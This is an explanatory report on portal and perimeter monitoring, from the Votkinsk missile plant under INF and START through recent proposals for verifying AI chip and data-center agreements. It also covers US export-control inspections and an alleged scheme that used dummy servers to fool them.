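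The host could protect its secrets by choosing the check that revealed least, but a vehicle that failed an easy check still faced a harder one. Weighing was the weakest check, because the host supplied the scales. The rules also let the host refuse to offer a different check if the monitors' equipment failed through no fault of the host, so the monitors bore the risk of breakdowns.

DTRA says that START, unlike INF, did not allow X-ray imaging, but Annex 5 lists imaging among the methods a host could choose for inspecting a container or canister declared to hold no missile. The monitors could not insist on imaging, and they had no right to image a canister declared to hold a missile.

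As a result, inspectors at the gate could have missed a multiple-warhead missile inside the canister of a single-warhead type. START checked for this separately by letting inspectors visit up to ten deployed missiles each year to verify that none carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type.

### Fences, exits and the equipment list

The host set the perimeter and built the fence. Both sides had to agree on the boundaries of a strip of ground around it, where the monitors could install equipment and go at any time. The monitors had to tell an escort first, as under INF, but the host had to keep one on duty around the clock and promptly provide a vehicle. If the host moved the fence, it had to pay for moving the equipment.

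As under INF, the plant could have one portal and up to two other vehicle exits. It could also have four staff doors, none wider than one meter, which was too narrow for a missile 1.76 meters across. The host had to block any tunnel or culvert under the strip and let the monitors examine it. It also had to warn them before an aircraft landed inside, except in an emergency, and before anyone put up a crane within 20 meters of the strip.

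Annex 9, the U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, lists what each side could install. The American list for the portal closely matches the equipment already in use at Votkinsk. Monitors could seal the gate at a road exit that was not in use and check later that the seal was intact. They could also place cameras along the whole fence, 50 meters or less apart. A complete ring around the 4.7-kilometer perimeter at Votkinsk would have taken about 94 cameras. The Soviet list includes a fence cable that signaled a possible break and its location.

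The annex also let the Americans authenticate their camera signals, but they had to send monitoring data unencrypted over the dedicated telephone lines or by satellite. The host could read everything that left the site, which gave it some assurance that the monitors were not using their equipment for espionage.

The monthly reports continued, giving Washington a running count of Russia's newest mobile missiles. Moscow received no such count from any American plant, which became a political problem when the treaty was about to expire.

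### Why the Americans left Votkinsk

START expired on December 5, 2009, 15 years after it took effect, and the American right to monitor Votkinsk ended with it. The two governments had disagreed for years about what should replace the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2010), Russia wanted a treaty with START's general structure and detailed counting rules. The George W. Bush administration preferred to adapt the looser Moscow Treaty of 2002, with an annex to keep some of START's monitoring.

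Russian officials objected that the monitoring had become one-sided. Since 2001, Americans had lived outside a Russian missile plant to monitor it, while no Russians monitored an American plant, and the United States was making no mobile missiles for them to count. In 1987, negotiators had addressed a similar problem by offering to let the Soviet Union monitor a disused production line at Magna, but the 2009 settlement included no such offer.

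American critics of the new treaty, among them Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, argued that the United States was giving up its best information on Russian missile production just as Votkinsk was building new types. Without monitors at the gate, a missile that Russia chose not to report might go into storage unseen.

The Obama administration replied that the new treaty would limit deployed missiles, warheads and launchers, and that American inspectors could check those limits without a portal. Officials also said that the Bush administration had already been willing to give up the portal. The Obama administration had the better case on verifying the treaty, because New START set no limit on missiles in storage and so none of its limits depended on a production count. But the critics were concerned about more than the treaty's limits. A country with many spare mobile missiles can reload its launchers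 in a war or expand its force quickly if the treaty collapses, and the portal had given the best warning of such a stockpile.

### What New START used instead

New START did not take effect until February 5, 2011, so neither side could inspect the other's strategic forces for the 14 months after START expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the new treaty's verification rules as "less costly and complex" than START's. The new rules relied on a shared database of weapons and sites, notices of changes to it, and inspections to confirm the entries.

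New START replaced the monitors at Votkinsk with a requirement that Russia notify the United States at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left the plant, which gave American satellites time to observe the departure. It also required serial numbers on every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, whereas START had required them only on mobile missiles and the Peacekeeper. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, in which inspectors checked serial numbers against the database.

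New START's system worked well for missiles that Russia reported. With a portal, the Americans could also check that nothing else big enough to be a missile had left by the gate. Under New START, they would discover an unreported missile only if a satellite detected it or an inspector later came across it. The change saved the cost of keeping 30 people at a gate for years, but it left the United States more dependent on Russian declarations and chance discoveries.

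It also depended on continued inspections, which both governments paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending most of its notices that year. New START expired on February 5, 2026, after the one extension that its text allowed. Since then, no treaty has required Russia to announce missiles leaving Votkinsk or allowed the United States to inspect them.

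### Portals for warheads

Arms control experts have also considered portals for sites where a state stores or dismantles nuclear warheads. In 1997 the U.S. Department of Energy included a monitored portal and perimeter among its options for verifying warhead dismantlement. Most of the rules that worked for missiles would need to change at warhead sites.

The first difficulty with monitoring warheads this way is their size. At Votkinsk, monitors could ignore ordinary trucks and one-meter doors because a missile was too large for either. A warhead fits in a van, and one person can carry the plutonium core of some designs. Monitors could not use length to decide what to inspect, so they would have to check every vehicle and person leaving.

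Measuring radiation is the obvious replacement. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested the idea on a real cruise-missile warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. Steve Fetter, Thomas Cochran and colleagues described the trial in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990). The team put a portable germanium detector, which separates gamma rays by energy, on the missile's launch tube. It detected uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main materials of nuclear weapons. The scientists estimated that the detector could probably have identified them from four meters away, without revealing the warhead's design in detail.

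Four meters is enough to cover a lane of traffic, but the Soviet Navy had agreed to the test and did not try to hide the warhead. A smuggler would shield a warhead with lead or another dense material. Inspectors could find the shielding by weighing or X-raying the cargo, but an X-ray sharp enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its shape.

The secrecy problem depends on what the host has to prove. If the host says that a truck carries no warhead, it can usually let inspectors search the truck. If it says that a container does hold a warhead, the most convincing evidence is the classified design. One proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the full measurement, compares it with a stored standard, and shows only a red or green light. The host has to be sure that the instrument does not leak the data. Inspectors have to be sure that the host has not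 rigged it to show green and that the stored standard came from a real warhead.

Dismantling warheads raises a problem that inspectors did not face when they tracked missiles by serial number under START. A missile left Votkinsk in one piece and kept its number until someone launched or destroyed it, but a warhead leaves a dismantlement plant as plutonium, explosives and scrap in separate containers. To account for the warhead, inspectors would have to record what entered and what left, and match the two without learning how the parts had fitted together.

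## Proposals to monitor the entrances of AI data centers, 2023 to 2026

Researchers first suggested portals for chip factories, and later for data centers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described the method used at Votkinsk and applied it to factories that make AI chips. A year later, in a two-sentence table entry, two other researchers suggested using it at data centers.

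### Portals at chip factories

Baker asked whether states could verify an AI treaty with methods they had already accepted for nuclear weapons. In an appendix, he imagined an agreement under which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and each state reports where its chips are. States could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, warehouses and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. The inspecting party would have to check whether a state was keeping many chips anywhere else.

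Baker suggested portals for the plants that make the chips, known as fabs. Monitors would look for unreported chips leaving. They would also look for chip-making machines and machine parts entering, because a fab with a secret production line could report the rest of its output honestly and still supply an undeclared site. Inspectors at Votkinsk had checked only departing cargo.

Like a missile, a chip has to leave the factory before anyone can use it. There are also few chip factories to monitor. Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, four of the main chipmakers, each reported fewer than 20 modern factories.

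For data centers, Baker proposed that inspectors choose identifiers at random from the state's list and ask to see those chips. They would also use video cameras and check the building's layout for hidden rooms. During a search, they would watch the exits so that nobody could carry out undeclared chips before the inspectors reached them. A data center would have something like a portal, but only on inspection days. Baker added that this was "not a policy suggestion." He wanted to show that methods with a good record in nuclear arms control could work for data centers.

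Random sampling keeps such inspections affordable. If a violation requires *M* chips out of a total of *N*, each random check misses the violation with probability 1 − *M*/*N*. The number of checks needed to detect it with probability *p* is therefore

n = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to check about 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If the violation needed 100,000 chips, 58,000 checks would be enough. For comparison, he estimated that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, examined roughly 140,000 items a year in its inventories.

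*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, including inspections of data centers. Inspectors would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. An agreement could also require continuous monitoring, with inspectors always at the facility. The paper cites START as a precedent, but the monitors at Votkinsk worked outside the plant, and inspectors looking for tampered hardware would have to work inside the data center.

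The same paper predicted that a cheating host would hide unauthorized hardware or falsify its records of what the chips had done. A portal could help detect hidden hardware that arrived after monitoring began, but it could not detect false records of what the chips were computing.

### The table entry that put portals at data centers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring" for data centers. Everything that enters or leaves a data center, especially AI chips, would pass through portals that the parties monitor jointly to prevent chip theft. Scher and Thiergart thought existing fences and cameras were "likely to be sufficient if they can be jointly monitored."

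The paper's brief entry on the method rated its feasibility "High" and estimated that it would take less than two years to design and put in place. It cited START's annex on inspections and continuous monitoring as earlier work. A note added that the parties might also want to monitor network traffic, since a trained AI model can be sent out of a building by cable.

Scher and Thiergart wanted to track chips because they expected secret data centers to be too easy to hide. Under their proposal, states would declare their data centers, and inspectors would visit and check a random sample of the chips. Continuous monitoring would become necessary if these visits were too infrequent to catch a host moving chips and using them elsewhere. They separately proposed cameras inside the building to show whether anyone was adding, removing or modifying chips.

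Scher and Thiergart's "High" rating meant that they knew of no major technological obstacle and that "the world basically knows how to do this." They based the rating on what they called "very optimistic assumptions": that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that thousands of people would be available for the work. They made their ratings quickly and reported "low confidence" in most of them.

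The rating therefore shows that states could build and share such a system. It does not include an estimate of how often the system would catch a host trying to evade it, although Scher and Thiergart assumed elsewhere that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion. A data center's existing cameras protect the owner's hardware from thieves, but under a treaty the suspect would be the owner or the owner's government, and the owner controls the guards, cameras and recordings.

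Joint monitoring would have to solve that problem, either with the inspecting party's own cameras or with a way to prove that nobody has altered the images. The inspectors at Votkinsk worked without such proof because they were on site, but someone watching a data center from another country would need it.

The experience at Votkinsk somewhat supports the two-year estimate. American inspectors were at the gate seven months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, and they were X-raying every departing missile almost 28 months after the signing. But Votkinsk was only one plant, and the two governments had agreed on what to look for.

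### A limit on accelerators outside monitored sites

Portal monitoring cannot detect AI chips that never reach a monitored site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, addressed this gap in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. The coalition would find existing AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities, and track new ones from the factory.

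Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center accelerator, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

This limit would make an inspector's job easier, because the mere presence of 50 accelerators in an ordinary office building would be a violation. Without the limit, they might be legal, and inspectors would have to find out what their owner was using them for. The limit would also simplify decisions at a portal, because any large shipment of accelerators would have to go to another monitored facility or a destruction site.

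The draft also limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴.

These figures suggest how many missing accelerators a portal would need to detect. If an H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its rated speed at 8-bit precision, sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A violator would need about 390 to reach 10²⁴ in 30 days. That is far fewer than the 10,000 chips in Baker's example, so inspectors enforcing this draft would have to detect much smaller losses. The number would fall further if the coalition lowered its thresholds as training methods improved.

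Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first, to verify what the host was using them for. They hoped that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later reduce the number of inspections. They acknowledged that verification might leak sensitive information but thought the risk was worth taking.

### What inspectors would need from the staff

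*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposed six layers of verification that rely less on watching buildings. None involves portal monitoring. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

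To find hidden data centers, inspectors would verify the chain of custody of AI chips, an unbroken record of who held each chip and where, by checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues treated cameras in data centers and checks of building layouts only as supplements, among methods they considered too limited in scope or too easy to circumvent.

Baker and colleagues view cameras less favorably than Scher and Thiergart do, but the two teams used different criteria. Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon states could set up each method, while Baker and colleagues looked for methods that could withstand a determined host. States could set up a jointly monitored camera quickly even if it wouldn't withstand such a host.

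Staff could help close that gap. Under the RAND proposal, employees would meet inspectors regularly and in person, so that an employer could not easily cut off a whistleblower. Employees could see some of what their employer had declared, and they might report anonymously or receive a reward. To protect secrets, interviewers would keep to a narrow set of agreed questions.

These measures would make it riskier to smuggle servers past a camera, because the host would need drivers, loaders, guards and technicians, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, and noted that these lists probably leave out the people who maintain data centers. But moving a few hundred accelerators takes far fewer people than developing a leading model, and a host could choose a small, loyal crew.

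The hardware layers would require much more physical access than a portal would. For the most precise results, inspectors might need a sensor or a recording device for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. People would also have to open some of the devices occasionally to check for tampering.

If inspectors already enter the building, a portal no longer spares the host from having them inside. It would instead be used to show that no hardware had entered or left between their visits, and therefore that the sensors covered everything in the building.

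Baker and colleagues also described a site where the *host* would guard the exit. The inspecting party would run a small, secure computing center to repeat parts of the host's work and check its declarations. Guards trusted by the host would check the operators on their way out to make sure none of them was taking the host's data.

### Portals compared with periodic inspections

Scher and Thiergart rated the main ways of locating accelerators as follows. The last column gives a weakness of each.

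| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting accelerators and checking identifiers on site | High | Under 1 year | The host can move hardware between visits |
| Portal and perimeter monitoring | High | Under 2 years | It covers only declared sites |
| Locating chips by signal timing | High | 2 to 4 years | It is imprecise, and a stolen key defeats it |
| Locating chips by GPS | Medium | 2 to 4 years | The host can fake the signals |

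Periodic inspections are good at finding large, lasting losses. If a host had removed 400 of a data center's 100,000 accelerators, inspectors who checked about 575 at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing, by Baker's formula. If the host had removed only 16, they would need to check about 14,400 for the same chance.

These figures assume that the accelerators are still missing when the inspectors arrive. A host that knew the date of an annual inspection could remove 400 accelerators for a month, train a model above the draft treaty's limit, and return them in time. Surprise visits help only if they are frequent. Inspectors who came at random times, averaging four visits a year, would have about a 28 percent chance of arriving during a given 30-day absence. With an average of 12 visits a year, the chance would be about 63 percent.

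A portal operates every day, so it could detect the accelerators both leaving and returning. The difficulty is the number of sites. Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide in 2023, though fewer held advanced AI chips. At the Votkinsk limit of 30 resident inspectors per site, monitoring all of them would take 3,000 to 30,000 people. By comparison, the IAEA covered the world's civil nuclear sites with about 2,900 inspections a year.

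Remote cameras would reduce the staff needed but introduce the authentication problem. Housing the accelerators in fewer buildings would also reduce staff, and Scher and Thiergart suggested this in 2024 as a way to simplify monitoring. Companies could still own their accelerators and use them over a network. Given these numbers, portals make sense for a few very large sites, while surprise inspections are more realistic for hundreds of smaller ones.

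### Chips that report their own location

The alternative is to have each accelerator report where it is. In the simplest version, a server at a known location sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored on the chip, and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes.

No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds proves that whatever signed it is less than 300 kilometers away. The host can make the accelerator seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the accelerator's location.

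This method has advantages over a portal because it needs no inspectors at the gate and can track an accelerator after it leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart also counted its low precision as a benefit, because a state could show roughly where its accelerators were without revealing the exact site.

The same imprecision limits what signal timing can detect. If a smuggler takes an accelerator to another continent, the timing will probably reveal it. If a government moves one to a secret building 20 kilometers away, the reply times may barely change. Signal timing is therefore better suited to catching exports than to catching diversion within a host's own territory, which is what portals are meant to detect.

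The main objection is that the method depends on keeping the private key secret. Someone who extracted the key could copy it to a cheap computer, leave that computer in the declared data center to answer the servers, and remove the accelerator. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a capable state with physical access to them. They expected more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, and then more than a year to make up most of the world's stock.

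They also described a faster option, sealing each existing accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. Opening the enclosure would disable the accelerator. Development might take one to two years, and production and installation another year. But workers would have to handle every accelerator to fit the enclosures, and each government would have to trust that the other had not built a secret bypass into them.

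Baker and colleagues gave reasons for caution about hardware security in general. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but not those in the chip itself. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and argued that it would be enough for chips to show evidence of tampering, as in the IAEA's approach to verification, rather than be impossible to break into. This standard is easier to meet, but an inspector then has to examine the accelerator for that evidence. Location reports would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them.

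Ansari also found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least developed. He cited an estimate that counting a chip's operations on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be widely adopted. An agreement reached before then would have to rely mainly on people and equipment at the site. Scher and Thiergart recommended pursuing both physical inspections and chip-based methods, since inspections could begin at once and chip-based methods might later make them less intrusive.

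### What governments have agreed to

All of these proposals came from researchers, not governments. In April 2026, Ansari said international plans to control AI through its hardware were still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage."

Existing national rules also included little verification. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, an executive order required developers to report large training runs from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. According to Ansari, all three relied on companies' own figures for the computing they had used and had no independent technical means of checking them. Governments that do not verify such figures domestically have little experience to draw on when negotiating international verification.

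American export controls on advanced chips have a purpose closer to that of a portal, because they work only if officials can find out where a chip goes after its sale. Ansari pointed out that the controls provide no way to track this.

Any agreement on portal monitoring would depend heavily on the United States and China. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that prominent figures in both countries had acknowledged the security risks of AI and shown interest in international rules. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that lawmakers in both countries were retreating from strict regulation for fear of falling behind the other country. Scher and colleagues conceded the same year that the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist.

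Better verification might ease that fear, and the nuclear precedents suggest starting small. Baker observed that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A comparable first step for AI might be to monitor one data center in each country. Reciprocity would be easier than it was for the INF negotiators, because each government could offer a working data center.

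## How officials check where AI chips are now, and the dummy-server case

The United States has no treaty right to watch the entrances of a foreign data center, but it already tries to find out where American AI chips end up. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can conduct an end-use check, in which officials visit a buyer abroad and look for the chips the buyer ordered. In March 2026, federal prosecutors alleged that smugglers had prepared for one of these checks by filling a warehouse with imitation servers.

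### What an end-use check involves

Sending advanced AI chips to China requires an American license. So does selling them to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer's office is elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A smuggler therefore needs a legitimate-looking buyer in a third country and a way to move the chips on after delivery.

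The chips may change hands several times before they reach a data center. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller means to divert the chips. BIS can read the export filings and shipping documents, but a smuggler can forge them.

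Avellar and Grunewald set out how an inspection should run. Before the visit, the company sends its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, its shipping and receiving records, and the names of the inspectors' escorts. At the site, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the company's inventory and with BIS's records. They photograph what they checked, with the time and place embedded in each photo, and report any discrepancies.

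The comparison is limited by BIS's records, which come from license applications and export filings. These show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it has now. If a company bought 10,000 accelerators and lawfully resold 3,000, it should have 7,000, but the export filings could still add up to 10,000. Inspectors would have to work out the current number from the company's own papers, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. Even so, a visit can expose a large fraud. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only that a company bought many chips can still notice that its building is too small to hold them.

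BIS cannot make many such visits because it has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. They propose reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and having exporters or independent auditors do more of the checking, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

BIS also needs help from the host country. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singapore police made on-site checks of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government persistently blocks such checks, BIS can put companies in that country on its Entity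 List, which restricts their access to American technology, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). The American commander at Votkinsk could not impose a comparable penalty when the Soviet side refused a scan.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle accelerators if it can rent them in Malaysia and use them over a network. BIS once advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that restricts such rentals, and the rule took effect on November 19.

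A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total of about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure.

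Even 750 H100s, at the sustained speed assumed earlier, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above that level.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes duties for the overseas data center itself. If it starts renting more than the threshold to a covered company, it needs BIS's authorization, even for chips it installed earlier. If it was already renting that much, it has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share computing work, so splitting the work among several buildings does not avoid the requirement.

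The data center must also find out who owns or controls its customers and show its suppliers that it has checked. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if the data center cannot or will not, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before the sale.

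Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's list of the reports' contents does not include serial numbers.

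BIS should learn more from these requirements about who is buying and renting accelerators, but it will not learn whether the accelerators are still in the building. It will also lose some information, because the November rule abolished Data Center Validated End User, a scheme that required approved data centers to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. In September, Avellar and Grunewald had suggested that BIS might require inventory records more widely.

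### Malaysia's missing import records

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects. In November 2026, news outlets reported that operators there would have to disclose how many GPUs they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, on a plan to collect operators' names and the locations of their facilities as well. Johari later said the requirement would apply only to GPUs under American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The requirement is not yet law, and the government expects to put a bill before Parliament in 2027.

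For now, the Malaysian government has little to check a declaration against. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers.

Malaysian officials have no clearer picture of the chips that leave the country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that on November 12 Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants and would need the shipping manifests before it could act. Malaysia has had special rules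 on exporting American AI chips since July 2025, but if a smuggler declares GPUs as something else, the manifest won't mention them.

The bill would also require operators to report their electricity use. The reports could expose a data center that had imported thousands of accelerators and used almost no power, but they are a poor way to count chips. Tom's Hardware gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of the newer B200 as 1,000 watts. Seven megawatts could therefore supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, before allowing for cooling, other equipment and chips running below full power. Johari has not said whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

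### What prosecutors allege about the dummy servers

The defendants in the March 2026 case are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded an American server manufacturer and sat on its board, Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer or charge it with a crime. It is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

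This paragraph describes prosecutors' allegations in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. The servers often went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. The buyer had a shipping company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

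To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the servers. They put some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. They later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Straits Times dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not report whether it succeeded.

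Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. A judge is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang was still a fugitive in October. Sun's plea does not prove the case against Liaw and Chang, whom the law presumes innocent. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases.

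### Why more serial numbers would not have helped

If the allegations are true, whoever set up the replicas exploited two limits of inspections. An inspector sees only what is in the building on the day of the visit, and a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the server is the one the number was issued for.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, and that an inspector who examines a replica has a probability *q* of recognizing it. If the checks are independent, the chance of finding at least one replica in *n* checks is

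P = 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

If the stickers are convincing, an inspector who only reads them has a *q* of zero, so *P* is zero even if the inspector reads every sticker in the building. If all the servers are replicas and *q* is one half, five checks will catch at least one about 97 percent of the time. But as at Votkinsk, a disguise that works once will probably work again, so it is better to test a few servers thoroughly than to read the labels on hundreds. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and inspecting the stickers for tampering.

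Video inspections and signal timing have similar weaknesses. In a video inspection, an auditor can ask staff to hold up a code to prove that the picture is live, but the servers it shows could still be replicas. Signal timing can't locate an accelerator in a box, because the chip has to be running and connected to a network to reply. The buyer in this case was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, so nobody would have expected them to reply.

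A more promising idea is to pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to an American embassy or consulate. If the chip were in China, the owner would have trouble delivering it in time. The staff who received it would still have to check that it was not a replica or a different chip relabeled with the same serial number.

### What a monitored exit would have caught

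Monitoring the warehouse exit around the clock would have exposed the alleged diversion only if the real servers had passed through the warehouse. The Department of Justice says the buyer was "purportedly" keeping the servers at the storage sites, so they may never have been there.

If they were, monitors could hardly have missed them leaving. Assuming a price of $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers, or about 80 a day for three weeks. Unmarked boxes might fool a guard looking for the manufacturer's name, but inspectors would find the servers if they looked inside everything above a certain size, as they did at Votkinsk. Monitors would have discovered the diversion within days, about three months before the August audit.

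If the servers went straight from the shipping company to China, monitors at the exit would have seen nothing leave and recorded no violation. The evidence would have been that servers the manufacturer had shipped never arrived at the entrance. To notice this, someone would have had to set a due date for each shipment and compare the manufacturer's shipping records with the gate log. The inspectors at Votkinsk did not have this problem because the missiles they were watching for started inside the plant.

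If monitors at the entrance had identified servers by their stickers, they would also have logged each labeled replica as a real server, and the count would have balanced. Later inspectors might then have trusted the log and looked less closely. The dates could still have exposed the scheme, because a server delivered in May should not first appear at the gate in August.

Monitors at the gate would also have missed any relabeling inside the warehouse. Cameras recorded the relabeling that prosecutors describe, but a recording helps inspectors only if they see it in time. The buyer could have avoided the gate by renting a different warehouse, unless the export license had required delivery to a monitored site.

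## How a monitored loading dock would keep count of servers and accelerators

A data center's loading dock could serve as its portal if every server and accelerator had to pass through it and inspectors checked each one in both directions. Scher and Thiergart give the general sequence, which is to locate the accelerators at the start through declarations and physical inspections and then keep them under watch. Most of the detail has to come from the rules for Votkinsk, Magna and START.

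### Why arrivals matter as much as departures

The INF inspectors checked only what came out. At Magna, the 1989 memorandum let vehicles enter "unimpeded," according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy. An accelerator can be used without ever leaving the data center, so a host could gain by falsifying the count in either direction.

| | Host declares an imitation as real | Host hides a real accelerator |
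|---|---|---|
| Arriving | The records show an accelerator that is actually somewhere else | The building gains an accelerator that is on no list |
| Leaving | The records show a departure, but the real accelerator is still inside | An accelerator leaves, but the records still show it inside |

Inspectors who watched only the exit could address only the bottom row. They would also miss combinations, since a host might bring in imitation accelerators as ordinary spare parts, install them in the racks, and take the same number of real ones out in the trash. Anyone who then counted the racks would get the right total.

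### The first count

The baseline inventory is the verified list of hardware present when monitoring begins. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the accelerators on site. Avellar and Grunewald want companies to supply records such as serial numbers and a rack map before an export inspection, and inspectors could use the same records to locate the accelerators.

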